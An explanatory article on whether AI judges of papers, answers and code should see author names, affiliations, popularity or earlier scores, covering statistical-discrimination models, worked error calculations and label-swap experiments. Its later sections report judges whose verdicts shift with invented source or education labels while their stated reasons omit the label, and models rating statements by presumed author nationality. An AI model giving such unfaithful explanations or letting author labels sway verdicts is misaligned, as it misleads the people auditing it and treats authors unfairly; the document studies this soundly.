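# Should AI Judges Be Blinded to Reputational and Social Metadata?

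## What an AI judge sees besides the work

An AI judge, or LLM judge, is a large language model used to score a piece of work or to choose the better of two. The work may be a chatbot's answer, a student's proof, a short story, a grant proposal or a scientific paper. Developers use AI judges to rank models on leaderboards and to produce ratings for training other models, because an AI judge costs far less than a panel of people.

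Conferences and funders now use AI to assess human work as well. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) attached one openly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 conference (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona piloted an algorithm that picks out immature project proposals before peer review and suggests their removal to a human overseer (López-Verdeguer and Carbonell Cortés). People still make the final decisions in both cases. *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same assurance for CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. But AI reviews now deserve more weight than they used to. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington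 (2026) found them better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Their remaining worries include a learned bias towards authors with the right institution, seniority or fame.

That bias depends on information that a judge often receives along with the work. The prompt may include the author's name, an upvote count, a claimed doctorate or another judge's score. All of this is social metadata, meaning information about a work's author, source, popularity or earlier ratings that is not part of the work. Whoever builds a judge has to decide how much of it the judge sees.

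### Scoring and choosing

A judge that assigns scores gets one item. A typical prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the model that it is an expert evaluator, supplies a question and one response, and asks for reasoning followed by a rating from 1 to 10. Many prompts add a rubric that defines each score. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) uses a rubric in which 1 means a clear falsehood, 3 a partly truthful answer and 5 a fully truthful one. Some prompts also include a reference answer to score against.

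In pairwise judging, the model gets two responses to the same instruction and picks one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines this as a function, *f*(*i*, *a*, *b*) → *s*, where *i* is the instruction, *a* and *b* are the responses, and the verdict *s* is either *a* or *b*. Social metadata is an extra input, *c*, which changes the function to *f*(*i*, *a*, *b*, *c*), and the debate over blinding is about whether the judge should get *c*.

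*RealMath-Eval* (2026) explains that pairwise judging is the usual way to collect preferences for training, while scoring suits tasks that need an absolute mark, such as grading. Comparing answers is sometimes easier than scoring them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and machines grade legal answers, cites a test in which a GPT-5.4 grader matched attorneys' orderings better when it compared pairs than when it used a rubric. But pairwise judges tend to favour an answer for its position or length.

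A cue, meaning one item of metadata that an experiment adds, removes or changes, affects scoring and pairwise choice slightly differently. In scoring, a small effect matters most near a cutoff. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at 4.0 on a scale from 0 to 5, so a drop from 4.1 to 3.9 turns an acceptance into a rejection. In a pairwise choice, a small effect matters when the two answers are closely matched.

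### One submission, step by step

In the AAAI-26 system, the author uploads a PDF without names on it. The system converts the PDF to marked-up text and gives both versions to OpenAI's GPT-5, because the model misread equations and tables when given only the PDF. GPT-5 assesses the paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It then drafts a review, criticises the draft and revises it. A different model checks the finished review for problems, and people inspect whatever that model flags.

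The file an AI judge reads can contain author information. At a venue that does not hide authors, names and affiliations are on the first page. AAAI-26 did hide them, but Biswas and colleagues still found several papers whose authors could be identified through acknowledgments or links to public websites with names on them.

Author identity can also reach the judge through search. In the significance stage, the model had a web search tool and instructions to use only published work from leading venues and to disregard preprints. Whatever its purpose, that restriction matters for anonymity because the AAAI (2026) rules for the 2027 conference allow authors to keep a named preprint of the submitted paper online. A search for closely related work could therefore return the submission itself, with the authors' names. *ScholarPeer* (2026), an AI reviewer with live literature search, includes a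 step that searches specifically for recent preprints.

An AI judge can learn how popular a paper is by the same route. Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, holds citation counts as well as titles and abstracts. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, searches it for prior work but gives its judge only the title and abstract of each candidate paper. A pipeline that passed on the whole record would also give the judge the citation counts and author names.

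A judge may also see material left over from earlier steps. Each AAAI-26 stage received the prompts and results of all previous stages, so the model could still see a remark from the story stage when it assessed significance. The instructions ruled out scores and recommendations, so the stages did not pass scores along. Other pipelines do. Kapetanovic and colleagues studied judges that evaluate a revised answer while the prompt still contains two short lines, one with the attempt number and one with the prior score. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) deliberately includes a score in the prompt from SciBERT, a smaller model trained on scientific text, with instructions to treat it as a Bayesian prior and move away from it only on "substantial evidence".

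Outside peer review, a pipeline that compares chatbots may leave each model's name beside its answer. A forum answer comes with upvotes and perhaps a profile that identifies the author as a cardiologist. When several AI agents discuss a question before one of them answers, the judge may also see the discussion, which is a form of peer context (other agents' or people's answers and opinions). In Guerra and colleagues' experiments, the prompt lists what six named people said about the question before giving the answer to grade.

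### Four kinds of metadata

| Kind | Typical fields | Where they enter |
|---|---|---|
| Source and prestige | author name, affiliation, model name, a "human" or "AI" label | author line, acknowledgments, links, search results |
| Popularity | citations, upvotes, downloads | database records, platform pages |
| Claimed expertise | degree, job title, years of practice | author profile, or the text of the submission |
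| Other judges' verdicts | an earlier score, a written review, peer opinions | revision loops, earlier stages, agent transcripts |

These categories overlap. In half of the trials with named peers, Guerra and colleagues gave one of the six peers a title such as "team leader", which adds claimed expertise to another party's verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) grouped the labels human, LLM, expert and unknown together as source cues, although "expert" is a claim about competence as much as origin. They also labelled authors by age, gender and ethnicity, which fit best under source.

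These kinds of metadata are still worth separating because they have different weaknesses. Anyone can claim a job title. An affiliation is easier to verify, but it describes the institution more than the paper. An upvote count sums the reactions of many people who may have read the paper carelessly, while an earlier score comes from a person or AI that had the same task as the judge.

### Hiding, removing and checking

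Blinding means withholding chosen metadata from the judge before it gives its verdict. In clinical trials, the clinicians who assess patients often do not know who received which treatment, because their expectations could affect the assessment. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a system for personalised content, used an AI judge that scored outputs without being told which experimental condition had produced them.

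In single-blind review, the reviewer knows who the author is, but the author doesn't know who the reviewer is. In double-blind review, neither knows who the other is. Under AAAI's double-blind rules, authors leave out names, affiliations and funding acknowledgments, and refer to their own earlier papers in the third person. Reviewers must not search for a preprint that names the authors, but a reviewer who finds one by accident can continue reviewing. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for computational linguistics conferences, asks reviewers not to search for related work until they have read the whole paper and formed a first impression.

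With an AI judge, double-blind review matters only in whether the judge can identify the author. AAAI-26 openly identified which review was AI-generated. Even strict double-blind review doesn't hide a work's popularity or other judges' verdicts. AAAI controls when reviewers see each other's verdicts. Reviewers who join in the second phase cannot read the first-phase reviews until they have submitted their own, and AAAI will show its 2027 AI reviews to the assigned reviewers only after they have submitted theirs.

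Metadata ablation shows which fields affect an AI judge's verdict. The tester removes fields singly and in groups (affiliation alone, then name alone, then both) and records how each removal changes the verdict. Testing groups matters because either field alone may identify a famous laboratory.

A consistency check gives the judge the same work again with a cue changed, to see whether the verdict holds. It needs a baseline, since language models can give different answers to the same prompt. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) lists repeated sampling on identical inputs among the tests before launch. *Aegix Pulse* had its judge score everything three times, took the median, and sent a dimension to a person if its three scores differed by two or more points or were all different. For example, if swapping a label changes 12 verdicts in 100 and asking again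 with nothing changed alters 5, then the label's effect is the difference, 7 in 100.

### Sensitivity is not yet error

Whether the judge should have ignored a cue depends on how the cue relates to the decision. Some cues are irrelevant to the quality of the work. Kapetanovic and colleagues made sure theirs were by drawing the prior scores in their prompts at random.

Other cues are evidence about the work, such as a score from a careful earlier reviewer or a specialist's name on a claim the judge cannot verify. Kapetanovic and colleagues themselves note that, in research on human raters, earlier scores can help people calibrate when individual ratings are noisy. The weight such a cue deserves depends on its reliability and on how much the judge can learn by reading the work.

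A cue can also be relevant to a different decision. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has reviewers ask whether a project should be done, whether it can be done well, and, in the words of its *Simplified Review Reviewer Guide to Evaluating Applications* (2025), "Are the expertise and resources in place to do it?" Reviewers can't answer that last question from an anonymous proposal. Yet the same framework is meant to curb reputational bias. SIUE's *NIH* (2024), a summary from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, explains that reviewers therefore assess the investigators only in the context of the research they propose. A laboratory's record of running trials is relevant to whether it can run the next one, but not to whether a proof in the application is valid.

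In the standard experiment, a judge compares answers A and B and picks whichever one is labeled "expert". The text stays the same, so once the tester has allowed for random variation, the experiment proves that the judge is sensitive to the label. One of the two verdicts must also be wrong, unless the answers are equally good. But the experimenter invented the labels. Someone who trusts the labels on medicine bottles will make mistakes if the labels are swapped, and this hardly shows that people do better without labels. To show that seeing a cue makes the judge less accurate, a tester has to compare its verdicts with and without the cue against a known right answer, with the cue as reliable as it is in actual use.

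Marioriyad and colleagues hold judges to a stricter standard, under which a faithful judge either ignores such labels or admits to using them. Ignoring labels that an experimenter made up would give the better verdict, but the standard does not automatically apply to a true affiliation or a real earlier review. Guerra and colleagues say that extra context may help a judge as well as sway it.

They also note that when an AI agent revises its answer after reading its peers' answers, and the judge has read those answers too, a lower rating may mean that the revised answer is worse, that the peers' answers swayed the judge, or both. The only way to tell is to have the same revised answer rated again with the peers' answers hidden.

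Stable scores prove as little as unstable ones, because a judge may ignore every cue and still make the same mistake each time. In Guerra and colleagues' tests, judges gave a score of 4 or 5 to 97.5% of answers known to be correct when they had the reference answer, but to only 73.3% without it. Blinding does not fix a judge that cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

### What each kind of evidence can show

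We can use theory to work out when a cue should improve a verdict and by how much, but not whether a particular model uses the cue that well. Controlled experiments measure what the model does. They keep the text the same and change one label, which shows whether the label causes a change in the verdict, but they have the weakness that the labels are invented.

Audits apply the same method to something closer to a real task. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) varied the affiliation, gender, seniority and publication history that AI reviewers saw with a paper. *Prestige over merit* (2025) paired invented author profiles with identical texts and had models review them blind and with the profile visible. Such audits can show whether a system would treat the same paper differently under another name, but not whether real authors with such profiles write better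 papers.

Field records involve real authors and real consequences, but they mix prestige with quality and seldom contain an independent measure of quality. Citations are the usual substitute. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that human review scores for 126 papers from one venue had a correlation of 0.568 with later citations, compared with 0.380 for the best of three AI methods. But citations measure popularity, which partly depends on fame, so a judge that relied on famous names might predict citations better without judging the papers any better.

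## When knowing the author should improve a verdict

Economists studying hiring worked out the case for using a person's identity in a judgement decades ago. An employer cannot observe how productive an applicant will be, but has an imperfect sign of it, such as a test score, and knows which group the applicant belongs to. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, sets out the model that Edmund Phelps published in 1972. Phelps's employer has nothing against either group and wants only the best estimate of productivity, yet two applicants from different groups with the same score can still get different estimates. Economists call this statistical discrimination, to distinguish it from taste-based discrimination, in which the employer would rather not hire members of one group, however good they are.

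Put an AI judge in the employer's place, with the quality of a paper as the unknown and the judge's own reading of the text as the test score. Phelps's formula then becomes:

best estimate = *w* × reading + (1 − *w*) × group average

The weight *w* is the variance of quality within the group, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the judge's reading error. If the judge reads perfectly, *w* is 1 and the judge ignores the group. As the reading error grows, *w* falls, until it is close to 0 for a judge that can barely tell good papers from bad and mostly repeats the group's reputation.

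### A worked example

In an invented example, a judge receives equal numbers of papers from two institutions. Paper quality averages 6 at the stronger institution and 5 at the weaker one, with a standard deviation of 1 at each. The judge's reading error also has a standard deviation of 1. The two variances are equal, so *w* is one half. A paper that the judge reads as a 6 gets an estimate of 6.0 if it comes from the stronger institution and 5.5 if it comes from the weaker one. The estimates differ even if the text is identical, because the judge is more likely to have overrated the paper if it comes from the weaker institution.

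The mean squared error of these estimates is 0.50. If we hide the institution, the judge has to treat all the papers as one pool with an average of 5.5 and a variance of 1.25, which is higher than the variance within either group. The judge should therefore now give the reading a weight of 1.25/2.25, or about 0.556. A reading of 6 becomes an estimate of 5.78 whoever wrote the paper, and the mean squared error rises to about 0.556. No other linear rule does better, and a nonlinear rule would barely reduce the error.

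So the label removes a tenth of the error, a real improvement that requires no ill will towards anyone. But the example assumes a large gap between the institutions, equal to the standard deviation within each. With a gap of half a point, the label removes only about 3% of the error.

### An editor who knows some of the authors

*When journal editors play favorites* (Heesen, 2017) applies the same reasoning to a journal editor who cares only about quality. The editor gets an unbiased but noisy report on each paper and publishes the paper if its estimated quality clears a threshold. (The editor may also write the report, which makes the editor much like an AI judge.) The editor knows the average quality of work by each author they know, but only the field's average for everyone else.

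Heesen assumes that known and unknown authors are equally good as groups. Even so, if the journal accepts fewer than half of its submissions, known authors get in more often, and their accepted papers are better on average than those by unknown authors. The editor has little information about unknown authors, so the estimates for their papers stay close to the field's average. The estimates for known authors spread out further in both directions, so a larger share of them exceed a high threshold. In *On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review*, McCutcheon (2020) calculates a simple case with every variance set to 1 and a threshold 2 points above average. The editor accepts 5.12% of papers by known authors and 4.16% of papers by unknown authors.

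The same thing happens when a judge reads one group's work less accurately than another's. Suppose both groups' work averages 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1, but the judge's reading error has a standard deviation of 1 for the first group and 2 for the second. A reading of 7.5 becomes an estimate of 6.5 for the first group and only 5.9 for the second. A reading of 3.5 becomes 4.5 for the first group and 5.1 for the second. Onuchic explains that these differences cancel out, so the average estimate is the same for both groups. But if the cutoff is 6, less of the second group's work passes.

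Heesen's result fails when the author's record adds nothing to the report on the paper. This happens if the report is perfectly accurate, if authors don't differ in average quality, or if their names don't reveal the difference. Heesen expects names to be most useful in the laboratory sciences, where readers have to trust that the author ran the experiment as described and took all the small precautions that no paper has room to list. In mathematics and the more abstract parts of the humanities, a careful reader can check the argument on the page. On this view, an AI judge gains nothing from knowing the author's affiliation once a computer has checked the proof.

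### How the advantage disappears

In the worked example the label's advantage is only 0.056, and quite ordinary failings can cancel it.

| Change to the example | Mean squared error with the label | Mean squared error without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.556 |
| The judge believes the gap is 2 | 0.5625 | 0.556 |
| Reading error falls to 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.208 |
| Reading error is 0.5 and the judge believes the gap is 2 | 0.210 | 0.208 |
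| Seeing the label makes the judge careless, with a reading error of 1.2 | 0.590 | 0.556 |

A judge that believes the gap is 2 puts the averages at 6.5 and 4.5, so it is half a point off for each group. Half of that mistake reaches the final estimate, which adds 0.25², or 0.0625, to the squared error. That is enough to make the blinded judge slightly more accurate. In this example, the label stops helping once the judge exaggerates the gap to a little under twice its true size, however well or badly the judge reads.

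Human reviewers make mistakes of this kind. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, concludes that conference reviewers gave students' papers lower scores partly because they held mistaken beliefs about the papers' quality. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* also concludes that reviewers' preferences for certain authors were not based on well-calibrated beliefs. A language model learns about institutions from text in which fame and quality are hard to tell apart, so there is no reason to assume it is better calibrated.

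Prejudice can also cancel the benefit. Heesen calculates how much prejudice this takes, assuming an editor who underrates women by a fixed amount and overrates men. One journal has noisy reviewers and would accept only 0.72% of papers if the editor didn't see names. With groups of equal size, seeing names leaves its readers worse off only if men's acceptance rate exceeds women's by more than 2.66 percentage points, which is a huge bias for such a selective journal. Another journal has accurate reviewers, an editor who knows relatively few authors, and an acceptance rate of 22.66% without names. Its readers are worse off if the difference exceeds 2.23 points. Heesen finds no general rule for which effect is larger, and notes that a real journal is unlikely to have the numbers needed to work it out.

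The label becomes less useful as the judge reads more accurately. When reading error falls to 0.5, the label saves only about 0.008. More accurate reading also limits the damage from a wrong belief, but it doesn't always narrow the gap in outcomes. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2025), in *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination*, find that better information about individuals corrects wrong beliefs about their group, which helps groups that employers underrate and hurts groups that they overrate, but it can also widen the pay gap between two equally skilled groups. For example, a judge that learns nothing from the text rejects everyone if the cutoff is above the averages it assumes for both groups. Once it can learn a little from the text, some papers clear the cutoff, and more of them come from the group it favours.

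The last row of the table concerns effort. The formula assumes that the judge reads just as carefully when it knows the author, but people may not. In an experiment reported in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin, 2025), evaluators received group-level information about performance and could then acquire information about the individual. On average they acquired too little of it, and their evaluations became more stereotyped. Even a small increase in carelessness can matter. In the worked example, the label loses its whole advantage if seeing it raises the reading error from 1 to 1.12.

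### Counting a reputation twice

The formula also assumes that the reading and the reputation are separate pieces of evidence. An earlier judge's score often already contains the reputation.

Suppose a first judge reads a paper from the weaker institution as a 6, averages that with the institution's mean score of 5, and correctly reports 5.5. A second judge receives the 5.5 and the institution's name, mistakes the score for a raw reading, and averages it with 5 again, which gives 5.25. A third judge who does the same gets 5.125. The score keeps falling towards the institution's mean even though nobody has learned anything new about the paper.

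A second judge can undo the first judge's adjustment if it knows what the adjustment was. If the first judge averaged its reading with a 5 and reported 5.5, the second can work out that the original reading was 6. McCutcheon argues that editors can likewise recover a reviewer's raw estimate if they know that the reviewer has already adjusted it. In Heesen's model, a biased reviewer does no harm if the editor knows the direction and size of the bias. If the editor takes the report at face value, the bias affects the decision, and it does more damage when the reviewer is otherwise accurate, because the editor then gives the report more weight. An AI judge that finds "prior score: 5.5" in its prompt usually cannot tell whether the earlier judge saw the author's name.

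Popularity can reinforce itself in a related way. Onuchic describes a 2019 model by Che, Kim and Zhong in which a platform rates sellers fairly, but collects data only when somebody buys from them. If buyers avoid one group of sellers, a good rating for one of its members becomes less informative, which gives the next buyers a reason to avoid the group too. The same could happen with upvotes if people mostly open posts by authors they have heard of.

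Judges can also make the same mistakes. If six judges each have an error variance of 1 and their errors are independent, the average of their scores has an error variance of 0.17. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that variance is 0.58, and adding more judges can't bring it below 0.5. Six runs of one model may well misread a proof in the same way, and six reviewers who all saw the same famous affiliation may all be biased in the same direction. A judge that treats either set of scores as six independent opinions will trust them too much.

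For the same reason, agreement means little among judges who have seen each other's verdicts. *Incentivizing Work to Be Reviewed* (2026) models an analyst who makes a first recommendation, followed by reviewers who can see it. Rewarding the analyst when the first and last recommendations agree makes sense if the reviewers bring new information, because correct recommendations then survive and mistaken ones get corrected. But if the reviewers simply copy, the two recommendations always agree, whether or not the analyst worked hard.

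### How authors respond

The analysis so far has held the papers fixed, but authors adapt to how others judge them. In the worked example, an extra point of real quality raises the expected score by 0.5 if the judge sees the institution and by 0.556 if it doesn't. If the judge sees the institution, moving from the weaker institution to the strong one also raises the score by 0.5, as much as writing a paper that is a full point better, even if the work stays the same.

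If a label is easy to fake, some people will fake it. Suppose half of the authors at the weaker institution claim to belong to the strong one and the judge accepts their claims. It overrates those authors' papers by half a point on average, and its overall mean squared error rises to 0.5625, again higher than with blinding. If the faking were known, the judge could discount the label, but honest authors at the strong institution would then lose some of the credit they deserve.

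Taylor and Yildirim (2011) study incentives directly in *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation*. In their model, an agent prepares a project and an evaluator sees a subjective signal of its quality. The evaluator decides in advance whether to also see the agent's ability, but cannot commit to an acceptance standard.

This inability to commit matters because the agent's effort is already in the past when the project arrives, and the evaluator then wants only to make the best guess about quality. An evaluator who knows the agent's ability therefore sets the standard too high for low-ability agents and too low for high-ability ones, compared with the standard that would best balance effort and selection. Able agents can expect acceptance with a mediocre project, and less able agents can expect rejection even with a good one, so neither group has much reason to try harder.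 Blind review holds everyone to the same standard. Taylor and Yildirim find that this often gives better incentives, although it ignores information that would help to select projects.

In their model, the evaluator prefers blind review when most agents have high ability, when agents value acceptance highly, or when the signal of quality is precise. The evaluator prefers informed review in the opposite cases. The condition about precision agrees with the worked example, which shows by a different argument that the case for showing a judge names weakens as the judge gets better at reading.

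Taylor and Yildirim assume an unprejudiced evaluator. *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts* (Droege, 2019) considers one who is prejudiced against women, with orchestra auditions as the main example. An applicant's CV contains useful information about ability and irrelevant information about gender, and the evaluator cannot use only the useful part. Droege finds that a sufficiently biased evaluator does better with a blind audition, because highly able applicants then work hard and less able ones stay away. Highly able women also prefer a blind audition in this case, but if the bias is weak, the women who gain from blinding are the less able ones. If luck affects performances enough, a blind audition is not certain to be better, even for a very biased evaluator.

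These models take ability as given. In a 1993 model by Coate and Loury, which Onuchic also describes, workers choose whether to pay for training, and employers see only an imperfect signal of who did. If employers expect few members of a group to train, they discount that group's good signals. Training then pays less, so fewer members train, which confirms the employers' expectation. The model also allows an outcome in which employers expect more members to train, more do, and everyone is better off. So a judge's belief about a group can be accurate and still help cause the group to do worse.

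### Equal treatment for equal work

Even an accurate and harmless belief about institutions can create a fairness problem. If the judge sees the label, a paper with a true quality of 6 receives an average estimate of 5.5 when it comes from the weaker institution and 6.0 when it comes from the stronger one. Without the label, the average is 5.78 in both cases. The blind judge makes larger errors overall, but it treats equally good papers equally.

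Heesen regards the unequal treatment as an epistemic injustice, in which an author gets less credibility than the work deserves and the editor is to blame. Heesen therefore recommends that all journals hide authors' names from editors, even where seeing the names would improve the average accepted paper. Heesen also rejects the compromise of showing editors a citation index instead of the name, because it would be just as unfair and citations may be a poor guide to an author's quality.

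McCutcheon replies that an editor can keep the names and still be fair by reviewing unfamiliar authors' papers more thoroughly. In the simple case above, suppose each paper normally gets two reviews. If the editor sends papers by known authors to only one reviewer, the acceptance rate for those papers falls from 5.12% to 4.16%, the same as for papers by unfamiliar authors. Accepted papers from both groups also have the same expected quality, and the journal needs many fewer reviews.

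This solution is clever, but it equalises the groups without protecting the individuals in them. A known author whose work is usually average for the field might write a paper 3 points above that average. With two reviews, the editor's estimate of the paper would average 1.5, already below the threshold of 2. With one review, it would average 1.0, because the editor relies more on the author's record. The same paper by a stranger would average 2.0. McCutcheon also concedes that few real editors know their authors' average quality even roughly, so this is not a strong argument for named review in practice.

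That concession matters because someone has to choose a policy when the numbers are missing. In *No Peeking*, Ballantyne and Celniker argue that blind review should be the default in science because it makes science more impartial and credible. Under that rule, anyone who wants reviewers to see a piece of information has to show that the task requires it.

Supporters of blinding can also reply that an AI judge doesn't need to see the label, even if the developer has reliable figures for each group's average. The judge can score the paper blind, and code can then combine that score with the group average. In the worked example, this gives the same error of 0.50. Reputation then counts once, with a known weight, and cannot affect how carefully the judge reads. But the good paper from the weaker institution still loses half a point.

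## Experiments that change only the author label

The simplest test of an author label uses two answers to one question and two labels, such as "human" and "LLM". The tester shows the judge both answers, with the human label on the first and the LLM label on the second, and records which one the judge picks. The tester then starts over with the same answers in the same order but swaps the labels. A judge that considers only the answers should pick the same one both times.

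Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit posts that explain facts in plain language, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a test set for creative writing. Each prompt contained the question, both responses and one sentence about each response, such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field." The judge had to return the number of the better response and a brief reason. The researchers set each model to always choose its most likely next word, to limit the role of chance.

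The researchers measured the verdict shift rate, which is how far verdicts move when the labels are swapped, and the cue acknowledgment rate, which is the share of the judge's explanations that mention the label.

### Flips and net shifts

Marioriyad and colleagues define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but in their tables they report how much the judge's rate of picking the first answer changes when the labels are swapped. For example, GPT-4o picked the first ELI5 answer 62% of the time when it was labeled "expert" and the second "unknown", and 44% of the time with the labels swapped. The researchers report this as a shift of 18%.

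At least 18 verdicts must have flipped to produce that difference, but many more may have, because flips towards the expert label and flips away from it cancel out. The same totals would fit 94 flips, with 56 towards the expert label and 38 away from it. That extreme is unlikely, but the published figure is still only a minimum for the share of verdicts that flipped. A figure near zero may mean that the labels had no effect on the verdicts, or that they flipped verdicts equally often in both directions.

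The net figure does at least remove any preference for the first story. GPT-4o picked the first LitBench story 78% of the time when that story had the human label and the other had the LLM label, and 62% of the time with the labels exchanged. It favoured the first story either way, whether because of its position or because those stories were better. Subtracting one figure from the other removes that preference and leaves a 16-point effect from the labels. The difference does not show whether the human label helped a story or the LLM label hurt it.

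### Experts, humans, machines and unknown sources

In February 2026, Marioriyad and colleagues extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. These are the LitBench results for source and education, in percentage points for the shift and as a share of explanations for the mentions:

| Judge | Shift towards "human" over "LLM" | Source mentioned | Shift towards "educated" over "uneducated" | Education mentioned |
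|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

The labels generally had less effect on judgments of factual answers. On ELI5, the human label added only 6 or 7 points when GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, Qwen3-235B or Llama3-70B was the judge. Across all judges and labels, including labels that dated an answer to 1950 or 2025, the average shift was about 18 points on ELI5 and 23 on LitBench. A judge has less to check in a short story than in an explanation, so it may rely more on the label.

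Marioriyad and colleagues conclude from both rounds of tests that judges rank sources in the order expert, human, LLM, unknown. The evidence for the full order is weaker than this suggests. They tested the expert label only with GPT-4o, only on ELI5, and only against "unknown". The claim that experts outrank other humans rests on comparing the 18 points that "expert" gained over "unknown" with the 7 points that "human" gained. The LLM label beat "unknown" by only 2 to 5 points.

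With 100 pairs, differences that small could be chance. A 6-point shift could come from ten flips one way and four the other, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. GPT-4o's preference for "human" over "LLM" on ELI5 was 4 points in the 2025 tests and 6 in the 2026 tests. The tables also don't include a second run with the labels unchanged, so we can't subtract the verdicts that would have changed anyway. But chance can't explain shifts of 45 or 74 points, so some of these judges plainly relied on the label.

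Gender and ethnicity labels produced no consistent preference. The gender shifts ranged from 6 points towards "female" to 4 points towards "male". This is reassuring about the average, but these are net figures, so individual verdicts could still have flipped in opposite directions and cancelled out.

All of these labels are blunt. Few real submissions come with a note that the author is uneducated, and when a prompt gives only one fact about each author, a model may reasonably assume that the fact is meant to matter. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) tested different wordings in a comparison of how well human and AI passages matched a literary style. People picked the AI passage 47.8% of the time with true labels and 61.5% of the time with the labels swapped. AI judges showed the same bias, picking the AI passage only 29.8% of the time when it had its true label. These first labels named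 GPT-4 and a human writer. The bias was similar when the labels were changed to "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and when the AI passage was credited to "an award-winning AI", so the preference for human authors doesn't depend on one particular wording.

### Why a judge's reasons are a poor audit

In the 2025 tests, the judges' explanations did not reveal these biases. No explanation mentioned a label, and those from GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, even where swapping the labels had changed the choice.

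The 2026 tests show that a judge's explanations can omit a label that shifts its verdicts, or include one that barely affects them. Claude-3-Haiku's verdicts on stories shifted by 65 points with the education label, which appeared in only 1.5% of its explanations. On ELI5, the author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3-235B's explanations, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. An auditor who searched the explanations for labels would suspect Qwen of ethnic bias and clear Claude of educational bias, probably wrongly in both cases.

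How often a judge mentions the author's education also depends on what it is judging. Qwen3-235B mentioned education in 76% of its explanations for factual answers but in only 13% of those for stories. The label shifted its verdicts on stories by 74 points.

The prompt may be partly why the judges didn't mention the label more often. They had to give their choice before their reason, so they had already committed to a verdict when they began to explain it. They also had to explain why the chosen response was better, which invites remarks about the response rather than its label.

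The effect of a label is the difference between what the judge did and what it would have done with another label. The judge has seen only one of those cases, so even a sincere explanation is a guess about the other. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) therefore changes cues such as confident wording while keeping the texts fixed, and checks whether both the rankings and the explanations stay stable. One remedy it tests requires the judge to commit to its evidence before scoring, and to score before ranking.

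### When the source changes the question

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, used a much larger sample. They had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each write 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, 4,800 in total. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the USA, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name.

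When statements had no source, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. Attributing them to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, at 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international relations. On those topics, agreement fell by 14.2 points for Grok 2 and 2.6 points for o3-mini. Whether the label said human or LLM made little difference here. The "LLM" label lowered agreement by less than one point in three of the models and raised it by 0.6 points in o3-mini.

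In the examples that Germani and Spitale print, the models' explanations do mention the source. Deepseek Reasoner gave 85% to a statement in favour of Taiwanese sovereignty when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", saying that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 gave 95% to a defence of universal public healthcare, but 0% when it came from "a person from the USA", saying that it did not fit the American system.

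So the models seem to have judged whether such a person would make the statement rather than whether it was right. Germani and Spitale describe this as a procedural shortcut rather than xenophobia, though they add that training models to please on political topics could also produce it. Averaging across topics would hide much of the effect because its direction depends on the topic. On the war in Gaza, Deepseek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people than with unattributed ones.

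These were ratings of agreement on contested topics, where no answer key exists. They cannot show which verdict was the better one.

### Expert and beginner labels on code

Judgments of computer code can be checked against a known answer. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. They removed all comments from the programs and added a single line at the top saying, for example, that an expert developer or a beginner had written the code. The judge then decided whether the program was correct.

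The beginner comment made judges stricter in 95% of cases. With the comment, GPT-4o accepted fewer of the correct Python programs (79.6%, down from 84.7%) but rejected more of the incorrect ones (71.0%, up from 63.1%). Half of the programs were correct, so its overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73.9% to 75.3%. On JavaScript, the comment lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall accuracy by almost five points. The model's acceptance of correct programs fell from 67.2% to 48.4%, while its rejection of incorrect ones rose only from 72.9% to 82.2%.

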